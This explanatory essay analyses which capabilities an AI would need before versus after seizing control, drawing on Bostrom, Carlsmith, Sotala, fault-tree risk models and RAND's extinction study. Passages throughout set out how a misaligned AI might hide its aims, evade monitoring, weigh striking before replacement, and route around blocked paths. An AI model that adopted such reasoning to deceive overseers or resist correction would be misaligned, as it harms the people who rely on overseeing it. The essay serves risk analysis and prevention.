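# The order of capabilities in AI takeover scenarios: what must come before control and what can come after

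## What a takeover scenario is and why the order of its steps matters

An AI takeover scenario describes how AI systems could gain decisive power over human affairs against people's wishes, in a way people could not reverse. Scenarios range from long stories with dates and invented companies to bare lists of steps. In almost all of them, the AI acquires abilities or machines, such as skill at hacking or a workforce of robots. Writers disagree about which of these an AI would need before it took control and which it could acquire afterward. Which warning signs to watch for and which precautions to take depend a good deal on the answer.

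AI takeover differs from several related concepts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. It distinguishes an active form, in which systems undermine oversight, from a passive one, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control gradually weakens. The passive form becomes a takeover only if people want the power back and cannot get it. People could also lose control without any AI gaining it, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues. This would happen if an AI wrecked the institutions through which people govern themselves, and then governed nothing itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI takeover from human takeover, in which whoever controls the most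 advanced AI uses it to seize power. Takeover also differs from human extinction, since it could leave people alive.

### Agents, goals and superintelligence

Takeover scenarios concern AI agents. Bengio and colleagues define an agent as a system that can pursue goals with little or no human oversight by adaptively performing complex tasks, using tools and acting on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. The terms "goals" and "prefers" describe what an agent's planning selects for, whether or not the agent is conscious.

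An agent is misaligned when it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. Developers can cause this unintentionally by rewarding a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. An agent may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained one to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

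Misalignment by itself does not amount to a takeover. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that people might also control a misaligned one if their safeguards are good enough. So a scenario has to explain how the safeguards fail, and that depends on what the AI can do.

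The most extreme ability that writers imagine is superintelligence. In an interview with Coda Story, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive abilities, and a general superintelligence as one that exceeds them in all fields, including common sense and scientific creativity. Many scenarios start with such a system, but writers disagree about whether it has to come first.

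### Why an AI might seek power, and why it might wait

An agent can seek power without being built to want it. Money, computing hardware and information help with almost any long-term goal, and an agent can't pursue its goal once people have switched it off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing an agent's power to reach its goals, whatever they are. Very different final goals therefore lead to the same intermediate ones, which researchers call instrumental convergence. The same reasoning gives a misaligned agent a reason to wait. A failed takeover attempt would alert people, who would probably shut the agent down or retrain it, so an agent that expects to be stronger later may do best to behave well now.

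That argument leaves out conditions that must hold before an AI would have reason to act on it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who concedes that he left the argument too vague in some of his earlier work, has set out these conditions and sorted them into agency, motivation and incentives.

To meet the agency conditions, the AI must be able to search over plans and choose among them, and its behaviour must result from that process (a language model might be able to plan but produce a given output without doing so). It must stick to the plan long enough to carry it out. The plans it considers must also include at least one for seizing power, which requires a fairly good understanding of the world and of its own situation.

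To be motivated to take over, an AI must care at least partly about outcomes in the world, and over a long enough time. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith's 2024 version of the same scheme, gives the example of an AI trying to get coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world wouldn't help it do that if the takeover took longer than five minutes. Carlsmith calls this step a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk. Companies want systems that can pursue a profit over the next year, and training for such work might produce an agent that cares about the next year, but it would not obviously produce one that cares about the whole future. The condition also affects the order of steps, because each thing an AI must build or learn before it can win control lengthens the attempt, and so lengthens the time horizon its goals must have. If a takeover required decades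 of preparation, only an AI whose goals reached decades ahead would have a reason to attempt it.

Carlsmith then considers the AI's incentives by comparing its best plan for seizing power with its best plan that doesn't involve seizing power. His example is an employee who considers stealing about $10 million from her company. She weighs how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money given that she would have to live on the run, how much she objects to lying and stealing, how likely she is to succeed (roughly 50-50), and how much she dreads getting caught. An AI may refrain from seizing power because of any of these factors.

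Carlsmith assumes a decision-maker that works roughly by expected value, so the comparison fits on one line. Let *p* be the chance of success, *S* the value to the AI of succeeding (after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means), *F* the value of failing, and *N* the value of carrying on as normal. An attempt beats carrying on when

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *N*, which is the same as *p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*),

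provided that success is worth more than failure. The worse failure would be, the closer to certainty the AI must come before it acts.

Suppose an AI values failure at 0, carrying on without a takeover attempt at 40, and success at 100. The threshold is then a 40% chance of success, so an AI with a 50% chance already does better by trying than by never trying. But suppose a year of preparation would raise its chance to 80%. Waiting then has an expected value of 80, compared with 50 for trying now, if nothing goes wrong in the meantime. During that year, though, the developers could replace the system, or another AI could move first. If losing the opportunity is as bad as failing, waiting is better only while the risk of losing it during the year is below 37.5%.

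Two opposite predictions in the literature are consistent with this calculation under different assumptions. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* notes that a digital system does not age, so it could gain from covert strategies longer than any human would plan. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) considers several AIs that could each win if they prepared for long enough. Every month of preparation gives a rival the chance to act first, so one of them might act on slim odds because it expects worse odds later. Sotala's case looks closer to the present, with several companies building advanced systems and replacing them often. A model that its developer will soon retire could not easily wait for decades unless it can first secure its own survival or count on successors with the same goals.

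### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom gave an influential early account of takeover in stages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He supposed a single machine superintelligence with no peers, set aside the question of its motives, and asked how it might come to dominate the world. His sequence has four phases:

1. **Before self-improvement.** Researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence, though at first human programmers do most of the work.
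2. **Self-improvement.** The AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Each improvement then speeds up the next, and by the end of the phase the system is strongly superintelligent.
3. **Covert preparation.** The AI forms a long-term plan and hides both its abilities and its aims. It gathers money and computing power, and it gets things done in the physical world by controlling existing machines or by persuading and paying people.
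4. **Open action.** The AI has become strong enough to drop the secrecy. It may strike at humanity directly, or simply build on such a scale that people cannot survive alongside it.

In Bostrom's account, the AI becomes superintelligent early and gains an independent industrial base late. He thought that physical help from one compliant human accomplice would probably be enough to complete the covert phase, and he had the AI build its own physical infrastructure in the open phase.

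Other writers soon turned the story into a sequence of steps. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) traces a path from a seed AI through self-improvement to superintelligence, and then to what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other assets "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments rely heavily on this last idea. If an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways, its aversion to failure would hardly matter, and it could probably find a way that it did not object to. Even a slight preference for having power would then be enough to make takeover its preferred option. A weaker AI would still have to weigh its desire for power against the risk of failure and its objections to the means available.

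Bostrom's sequence is one possible story, and he himself warned against fixating on the concrete details of any scenario. Sotala objects that focusing on a single story hides the alternatives and invites critics to reject the whole concern because the story depends on so many specific assumptions. One alternative is an AI that has only the few abilities a takeover requires and is unremarkable at everything else. Bostrom's AI has no rivals and can prepare until success is almost assured, so it may well acquire far more capability than it needs. The fact that it becomes superintelligent before attempting a takeover therefore shows what a patient AI would choose, not that a takeover requires superintelligence.

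### What "an AI would need robots" can mean

When people say that an AI would need robots, they often conflate two claims. The first is that an AI could not take control without robots, because people would still control the physical infrastructure and could cut the power or retake a building. The second is that an AI already in control would need robots at some point in the following decades, because chips fail and power stations break down, and the people who repair them might die or refuse to keep working. One can accept the second claim and still reject the first.

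*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, includes a short illustrative story in which both kinds of need appear. An AI gathers resources and influence until it can confidently overpower humanity, then attempts to do so. It could also research robotics, nanomachines and chip manufacturing to rebuild the infrastructure it needs after the takeover. The robots in this story are for use after the takeover, even if the research on them begins earlier.

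The two claims require different evidence. Whether robots must come before control depends on whether people could stop an AI without robots, and whether people it had deceived, hired or threatened could do the physical work instead. Bostrom's remark about a single accomplice is a guess at an answer. Whether robots must arrive in the decades after control depends on how long existing hardware would last, how long people would keep maintaining it, and how quickly an AI in charge could build replacements. The limits of present-day robots are strong evidence against a takeover next year if robots must come first, but weak evidence if the AI could take control first and then spend twenty years improving them.

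The order also affects which precautions would work. If an AI needs robots before it can take control, a world with few capable robots is safe from takeover for now, and governments could monitor robot production for warning signs and restrict it as a safeguard. If the AI needs robots only after taking control, a government watching robot factories might see nothing unusual until the AI had already won. Its effort would do more good where the AI's early steps take place, perhaps in computer networks or in the offices of people with authority.

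The order of steps also affects how to interpret forecasts. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. Their disagreement is relevant to predicting when a takeover could happen only if AI systems must become self-sufficient in this way before they can take control.

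Experts disagree sharply about whether a takeover will happen. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider even human extinction a plausible result of losing control of AI. Others consider such outcomes implausible because they expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Experiments have not settled the disagreement. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. This rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier and have since been surpassed by newer systems.

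Claims about order can be assessed before this dispute is settled, because they concern only what an AI would need at a given moment *if* it were to succeed. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at, say, one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two can agree on whether an argument about robots holds. If anything, the dispute depends on claims about order. A sceptic who expects that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities must have some idea of which capabilities are necessary, and Bengio and colleagues find that experts do not agree on this.

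## What it means to say that one capability must come first

Whether an AI needs robots, or anything else, before it wins control depends on how it takes over. A route is one complete way for a takeover to happen, including all the capabilities and access it needs. Routes can differ in what they need, so it is safer to ask what each one needs, and when, before asking what they all share.

### Three kinds of requirement

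A prior requirement is something that must be in place before the AI can win control by a given route. Something qualifies if removing it, while leaving the rest of the route unchanged, would stop the AI from winning. A clear example is some means of affecting the world outside the AI's own computer. If nobody reads the AI's output and no program acts on it, the AI can't take control, however good its plans are.

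An AI must be able to withstand a counterattack before it can take over, because a takeover is by definition something people cannot reverse. This is a borderline case, since the AI would use that ability only after seizing power. But an AI that holds a country's command systems for an afternoon and then loses them to the army has not taken over, so whatever it needed to keep them must come first.

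A deferred requirement may be missing when the AI wins control but must be in place by a later deadline. The ability to replace worn-out chips is a clear case. Existing chips would go on working for a while, so an AI could win control with no way of making new ones, as long as it found a way before too many had failed. (People who kept making chips for it would do.)

Some capabilities are harder to classify because the AI needs them only after it wins control, but too soon to start building them then. Suppose, for illustration, that existing chips last three years and that building a new chip industry takes five. The AI does not need the finished industry when it wins control, but it must have started building at least two years earlier. The partly built industry is therefore a prior requirement, even though the finished one is a deferred requirement. In general, if existing stocks last *b*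 years and a replacement takes *c* years to build, where *c* is larger than *b*, the AI must start building at least *c* − *b* years before it wins control.

A later technology is one an AI might build after winning control but does not need in order to win or keep it. Probes to other stars clearly qualify, while faster chips are a borderline case. An AI with no rivals could perhaps rule indefinitely with the chips it had, but an AI whose rival kept improving might fall behind and lose. For that AI, faster chips are a deferred requirement, and how soon it needs them depends on how fast the rival progresses.

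Robots are a prior requirement if an AI could not take control without them, and a deferred requirement if it could take control without them but would need them in the following decades. They are neither if people would go on doing the physical work for as long as the AI needed it, though the AI might still build robots later for convenience.

A common requirement is a prior requirement shared by every route under consideration. We can say that an AI could not take over without something only if it is a common requirement, and even then the claim covers only the routes people have thought of.

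### Four reasons for an order

Someone who says that capability A must come before capability B may have a logical, causal, strategic or economic reason.

If capability B includes capability A, then logically B can't come before A. A general superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, exceeds people in all fields, including hacking, so no AI could become generally superintelligent first and learn to hack well afterward. No discovery could overturn this order. But an AI could learn to hack well without ever becoming generally superintelligent. Sotala argues in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that the capabilities that could lead to catastrophe might emerge anywhere between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence.

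A causal order holds when the AI uses capability A to build capability B. In Bostrom's story, an AI uses its skill at designing AI to become superintelligent. Claims that A must come first often fail because there is another way to get B. An AI that can't design a robot may still be able to buy one or take over one that somebody else built. Anyone who argues that robotics research must come before robots has to explain why the AI couldn't get them in these ways.

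Strategic reasons depend on the AI's prospects. The AI could act without A, but its chance of failure would be high enough to put it off. Take again the AI that needs better than a 40% chance of success to gain from an attempt, and suppose that hidden copies of itself would raise its chance from 30% to 60%. It does best to wait until it has the copies. Then its developer decides to replace it next week, and carrying on is now worth only 20 to it instead of 40. The threshold drops to 20%, and the AI does better to act at once, without the copies. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

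So a strategic requirement restrains an AI only while the AI can safely wait. Sotala adds that an AI that turns on its developers may want only enough independence to survive takeover attempts by stronger AIs. That is a smaller goal than taking over the world and might take less preparation. In one of his example scenarios, many AIs of modest ability rebel early because they fear stronger rivals, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. If an AI lacks a strategic requirement, people can expect any attempt it makes to be more likely to fail, but they can't count on it not to try.

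An economic order means that A is likely to be developed sooner, perhaps because it is cheaper or because customers will pay more for it. For example, one might expect AI to become excellent at programming before plumbing, because digital work requires no new machinery. That forecast about investment and engineering may well be right, but it doesn't imply that an AI must be good at programming before it can do plumbing, or that it needs either skill to take over.

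We can test whether one capability must come before another by imagining them in the reverse order. If the takeover route would work just as well had superb plumbing robots gone on sale first, the original order was only a forecast. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before any program could write a competent essay, but a program doesn't need to master chess before it can write essays.

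Forecasts of this kind are still useful because they suggest which route will become possible first. But a cheap new motor or a large government programme could reverse an order based on economics within a few years, and two capabilities may arrive close together anyway. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, point out that the capabilities of AI models tend to improve together. A model that is good at one part of a cyberattack is likely to be good at other parts too.

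People can mistake an economic reason for a causal one. Even if AI will be superintelligent by the time good robots exist, it doesn't follow that a takeover with robots requires superintelligence. The premise is only a forecast about two dates. If robots improved faster than expected, a less intelligent AI could use them.

### Having a capability and being able to use it

An AI model that could run a car factory can't use that ability unless it is connected to one. It would need access, such as a network link and working passwords, as well as machines that respond to its commands. Often it would also need authority, meaning that people carry out its decisions. Each of these can be a separate requirement that must be met first.

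Jackson and colleagues therefore call capabilities sources of risk, not risks in themselves. They consider standard tests much more useful for showing whether a model has a capability than for showing how likely or how harmful its use would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats a capability score as an input to a risk model, not its result. For example, a high score on a test of factory management shows that one requirement of a route may be in place. Checking the other requirements would mean finding out which factories take orders from AI systems and who could overrule those orders.

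Authority can also make up for a lack of capability. Sotala observes that whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal would need no more than human intelligence to start a world war. An AI that starts with nothing must get everything it uses through persuasion or hacking, while one that already manages a large part of the economy has much less left to acquire. It is hard to say how capable an AI must be to take over without saying what people have already put under its control.

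People might give an AI a great deal of power. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes three ways an AI could come to act autonomously: it could escape, people could release it, or it could end up in charge while still confined. People might release it to keep up with competitors, because they thought confinement was wrong, because they believed it was safe, or because they were desperate. Sotala's example of commercial pressure is automated trading. Financial companies went on trusting algorithms with enormous sums even after Knight Capital lost $440 million through a software fault in 2012.

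An AI could end up in charge while still confined if its advice were nearly always good. Officials who followed the advice could not easily be blamed for the results, while those who rejected it would be taking a personal risk. After a few years the AI might in effect be making the decisions, though its formal role had never changed. Nobody could say exactly when it acquired authority, which makes this requirement hard to watch for.

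Access may also come before capability. Suppose a company connects an AI system to its factories to schedule maintenance, and two years later replaces the model with a much stronger one that keeps the same access. The route then opens through a routine software update, and an inspector who looked only for new connections between AI and industry would miss it.

The level of capability that a route requires can also change. Sotala notes that how good an AI would have to be at biological warfare depends on how good the world's biological defences are. If those defences weaken, an AI could meet the requirement without having improved.

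### Fault trees

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to show how requirements combine. They put the event they want to prevent at the top and work backward to its causes. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of fault trees was in the *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report that estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident.

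Logic gates connect the events in the tree. Every event below an AND gate must occur for the event above it to happen, while any one event below an OR gate is enough. Engineers can use the finished tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of events that together bring about the top event, with no event that could be left out. If the top event is a takeover, each minimal cut set is a route to it, and a common requirement is an event that appears in every set.

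According to the forum post *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a disaster that requires several conditions together (a conjunctive model) can be no more likely than the least likely of them. If any one condition would cause the disaster (a disjunctive model), it is at least as likely as the most likely of them. The post cites Carlsmith's work as an example of the conjunctive approach. Sotala, who objects to relying on a single story, prefers the disjunctive approach and concludes that people have to deal with every route to disaster.

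A route to takeover works only if every step on it succeeds, but a takeover needs only one route to work. Sceptics are therefore right that each extra step makes a particular scenario less likely. Sotala is also right that a takeover becomes more likely as the number of possible routes grows. A step that is indispensable on one route may be unnecessary overall, because another route may not require it.

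A route to takeover opens when the last of its prior requirements arrives, and a takeover becomes possible when the first route opens. Suppose a digital route will open in year 5 and a route through advanced nanotechnology in year 20. Delaying nanotechnology by ten years would not change the earliest possible date of a takeover. That date would move to year 6 if the last requirement of the digital route arrived a year late.

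Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew a fault tree for AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Near the top, an AND structure joins six conditions:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
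- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Further down, the tree branches into alternatives, such as different ways to build the first AI. Superintelligence is a common requirement in this tree only because Barrett and Baum chose to study catastrophes that superintelligence causes. They say other AI scenarios could also do great harm. A common requirement may therefore reflect the scope of a model rather than a fact about the world.

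A small slip in Barrett and Baum's paper shows how much the choice between an "and" gate and an "or" gate matters. They write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if measures to contain the resulting superintelligence fail. In their next sentence, the AI gains its decisive advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. The second version fits their definition of containment, since either barrier could stop the AI on its own. If each barrier failed 30% of the time, independently, the AI would get through 9% of the time if both had to fail and 51% of the time if one failure were enough.

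Elsewhere they mark gates "AND/OR?" because they do not know which is right. For example, they could not say whether safe goals require precautions both before and during self-improvement, or whether either would be enough. This seems a sensible way to record ignorance, and many arguments about takeover could use the same mark.

An ordinary AND gate shows that an AI needs two things but not which comes first. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) adds a sequential AND to attack trees, a similar kind of diagram that security analysts use. An attacker satisfies this gate only by completing the steps in a fixed order. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) allows a partial order, in which some steps must precede others and the attacker can take the rest in any order or at the same time. Takeover routes probably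 have a partial order too. An AI may need both money and hidden copies of itself before it wins control, but it could get either one first.

A sequence also cannot be circular. If an AI needed a robot workforce to win control, and needed control to build a robot workforce, the route could never begin. Anyone who thinks the route is possible has to explain how the AI could get one without first having the other. For example, companies might build the first million robots for ordinary commercial reasons, and the AI would need only to take them over.

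### An invented example with three routes

A simple example shows how much the structure matters. All its numbers are illustrative, and nobody should read them as estimates. Suppose that there are three routes to a takeover, and that each requires the AI to plan for a long time without being discovered. Assume for now that the AI can certainly do this. Each route then has some chance of opening, which means that everything else it needs falls into place:

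- **Digital route:** the AI works through computer networks and through people it has persuaded to help. Chance of opening: 0.10.
- **Delegated industry:** the AI persuades people to put it in charge of companies and factories, and later uses them against their owners. Chance of opening: 0.10.
- **New physical technology:** the AI develops something that existing defences cannot handle, without having to persuade anyone. Chance of opening: 0.05.

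If any route opens, the AI takes it and succeeds. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one opens is one minus the chance that all three stay closed:

1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.23.

If governments made the new physical technology impossible to build, the total risk would fall only to 1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.19, even though the technology is strictly necessary on its own route. Blocking persuasion would reduce the risk much further, to 0.05, because it would close both the digital route and the delegated industry route.

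Concealed planning is the only common requirement, so a defence against it reduces the total more than an equally successful defence against persuasion. If better monitoring cut the AI's chance of planning undetected from 1 to 0.5, the total would fall by half, from 0.23 to a little under 0.12. Blocking persuasion completely would lower the total further, to 0.05, but a defence against persuasion that worked half the time would lower it only to 0.14.

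The routes are probably not independent, because an AI clever enough to open one is probably clever enough to open others. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence and that the assumption "is rarely justified". It is convenient, though, because modelling the connections is laborious. Five quantities have ten pairs to consider, and ten have forty-five.

The total is lowest, at 0.10, when the routes overlap completely: the digital route and delegated industry always open together, and new physical technology becomes available only when they do. Preventing the new technology then achieves nothing, because the AI always has another route. The total is highest, at 0.25, when no two routes ever open together. Progress on one route can also make another easier. Sotala notes that an AI that had gradually acquired a great deal of power could later find a way to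 make itself far more powerful.

An AI that is blocked on one route may also switch to another. Jackson and colleagues warn that most risk models are static, with one likely line of attack against a fixed defence, whereas real attackers change tactics. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose first hundred fraudulent messages fail. The attacker learns from those failures, so a model in which the next attempt is just like the others will underestimate the danger.

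Suppose an AI that cannot persuade people puts its effort into new physical technology instead, and raises the chance that this route succeeds from 0.05 to 0.15. Blocking persuasion then leaves a risk of 0.15, three times the result of the simple calculation. If people block the new technology, the AI might put more effort into the digital route and raise that route's chance from 0.10 to 0.12, for a total risk of 0.21. But an AI that cannot plan in secret cannot switch to another route, because all three need secrecy.

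| Measure | Independent routes | Complete overlap | Independent, but a blocked AI switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Block new physical technology | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Block persuasion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Halve the chance of concealed planning | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

An AI could also switch methods within a route. The digital route may require only that people cooperate, and an AI could persuade, pay or threaten them to do so. Persuasion would then be one input to an OR gate rather than a requirement, and a defence against persuasion alone would achieve much less than the table suggests.

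People can also intervene at different points on different routes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps one pathway for a sudden loss of control and another for a gradual one. On the sudden pathway, which Chin bases on a fictional scenario, most of the useful measures come early, such as halting development when AI systems get close to dangerous levels of automated research. On the gradual pathway, people want the AI to be generally competent, so most measures have to come later and deal with how society uses that competence. Delegated industry resembles the gradual pathway in this respect. Few governments would forbid an AI to be good at running factories, but governments could limit how many factories it runs and require that people be able to take them back.

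The example also assumes that its list of routes is complete. In Sotala's gradual takeover scenario, companies and governments hand over one function after another to AI systems, despite knowing the risk, because the systems are profitable and work well. The AI would not have to hide anything. Adding such a route to the example, with an independent chance of 0.05, raises the total to 0.27. Concealed planning is then no longer required by every route, and halving its chance lowers the total to 0.16, a reduction of about two-fifths instead of half.

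## Control, extinction and the point of no return

To draw a fault tree, you first have to choose the event at the top, and people who discuss AI catastrophe often choose different ones. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), collected several estimates of "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10% to 20%. But Axios points out that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people could therefore agree about everything AI will do and still give very different numbers.

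Lists of requirements have the same problem, because the requirements depend on the outcome. An AI that aims to rule the world must be able to keep power, but it may not have to kill many people. Killing everyone requires reaching even the most remote villages, though an AI with that aim may have no interest in ruling. People could lose their last good chance to prevent either outcome while every AI is still following instructions.

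### RAND's study of extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the US research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. Vermeer explains the hypothesis in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. The team asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

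This is a much higher threshold than those other researchers use for a "global catastrophe". The review *Extinction of the human species* cites thresholds of 10 million deaths and of a tenth of the world's population. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would far exceed both, yet it would leave more than 800,000 people alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species, so even a death rate of 99.9999%, which would leave about 8,000, might not cause extinction. The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach, because many would have survived by living somewhere remote or isolating themselves.

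The team examined three threats that people commonly regard as existential.

**Nuclear war.** An AI might start a nuclear war if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived the officials who make them, or if it gained control of the weapons without permission. Vermeer and his coauthors found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, Vermeer writes, the explosions could not reach everyone and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

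**Pathogens.** The authors could not say whether engineered diseases were a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. They thought such diseases might kill nearly everyone they reached, but some communities would isolate themselves. The AI would have to find and kill those people separately, while the workers who kept its power stations running were also dying.

**Geoengineering** is the scenario in which the team came closest to refuting its own hypothesis. People could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But industry can also make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat". The RAND team added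 that it was unclear to them how AI would be instrumental in it.

An attacker could also combine methods, using one against the survivors of another. And a population that had shrunk to a remnant might die out in the next natural disaster without any further attack. The authors concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, but that it was possible. They named four things an AI would need:

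- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that some of them help and the rest do not notice in time;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, so in a fault tree they would be inputs to an AND gate. The case for the last is weaker than for the others. The stated reason for including it is that an AI would have to keep attacking survivors after society had begun to collapse. This is convincing for a pandemic but less so for geoengineering. The gases would keep heating the planet even if the AI stopped running, so an AI that did not care about its own survival might not need to outlast its victims. The Sociable's summary of the geoengineering case lists only large-scale manufacturing,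 concealment and the objective itself as requirements.

### The reply from the Existential Risk Observatory

A month later the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It first objects that RAND gave no reason why a very advanced AI should restrict itself to three kinds of attack that people already know about, and that researchers cannot expect to predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are. This is a fair warning against treating the three cases as a complete list, but it does not show that any other attack would work. A reader who commented on the reply asked for a concrete counterexample.

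The reply's main argument does not depend on unknown weapons. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength, and destroy enough of their opponents' ability to resist, that the rest give up.
2. Winning control therefore takes far less force than killing everyone.
3. Whoever has control can bring about extinction afterwards, by any means and over any length of time.
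4. So an AI could cause extinction even if it was far too weak, at the start, to kill everyone directly.

The Observatory adds that an AI might need even less force if it could manipulate people's beliefs through the media or hire people with stolen money.

#### What Rotterdam shows

The Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 as evidence for the first two steps. By its figures, the bombing killed 1,150 people, about one in 7,800 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the whole country then surrendered.

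The arithmetic is right, but the ratio leaves out the German invasion, which began four days before the bombing and killed about 2,000 Dutch soldiers. Including them nearly triples the ratio, to about 0.035%, which is still tiny. A more serious problem is that a count of deaths leaves out the force the Germans still had, which the Dutch commander also had to consider. A German army was already deep inside the country, and the bombers could have gone on to Utrecht. An AI that hoped to win a surrender after killing so few people would need a comparable threat in reserve.

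The surrender also covered only the Dutch army, not all 9 million people. The queen and her government had escaped to London and stayed in the war, and Allied troops freed the country in 1945. German rule over the Netherlands would not count as a takeover in the sense used here, because people reversed it.

Bombed countries also don't always give up. German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain in 1940 and 1941, a share of the population more than six times as large as in the Rotterdam example, but Britain had the sea between itself and the German army, and it fought on. A Dutch general could order the whole army to stop fighting, but nobody could surrender on behalf of humanity, so an AI would have to defeat, deceive or win over many governments, several of them with nuclear weapons. Most Dutch people could also expect to live through an occupation, whereas people who believed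 that an AI meant to kill them all would have much less reason to give in.

The example shows that a country can lose control of its own affairs while almost everyone in it is still alive. But we can't infer from it how much force an AI would need to gain control of the world, or whether the AI could keep that control.

#### From control to extinction

The occupation of the Netherlands is better evidence for the third step. In the years after the surrender, the occupiers used Dutch population registers, officials and police to deport and murder more than 100,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the country. In the discussion below its reply, the Observatory says more generally that a ruler can order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons on a false pretext. An AI with lasting control would also not need to hurry.

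This comparison is limited because people who help a ruler kill others generally expect to survive themselves. An AI that meant to kill everyone would at some point have to deceive its last helpers or replace them with machines.

Even so, an AI that took control first would not need most of the four things on RAND's list until afterward. It would not need to aim at extinction from the start, because it might seize power for some other purpose and only later find people in its way. It could order the people it ruled to build chemical plants or weapons. It would not have to manage without human maintainers until the last of them died. It would probably still need persuasion or deception to win power, but could then use threats instead.

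The Observatory also criticises RAND for assuming that an AI would need capable robots to spread a disease, when it could hire or trick people into doing the work. This criticism seems partly mistaken, because RAND's report, according to The Sociable, said that an AI would need either human assistance or capable robots. Either might be enough at the beginning of such an attack, but few human helpers would be left by the end.

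The third step is only that a ruler *can* cause extinction, which the Observatory qualifies with "if desired". An AI in control might keep people alive because they were useful, or because its goals gave it no reason to harm them. Someone who believes there is a 20% chance of a takeover therefore need not also believe there is a 20% chance of extinction.

#### How much of the study survives

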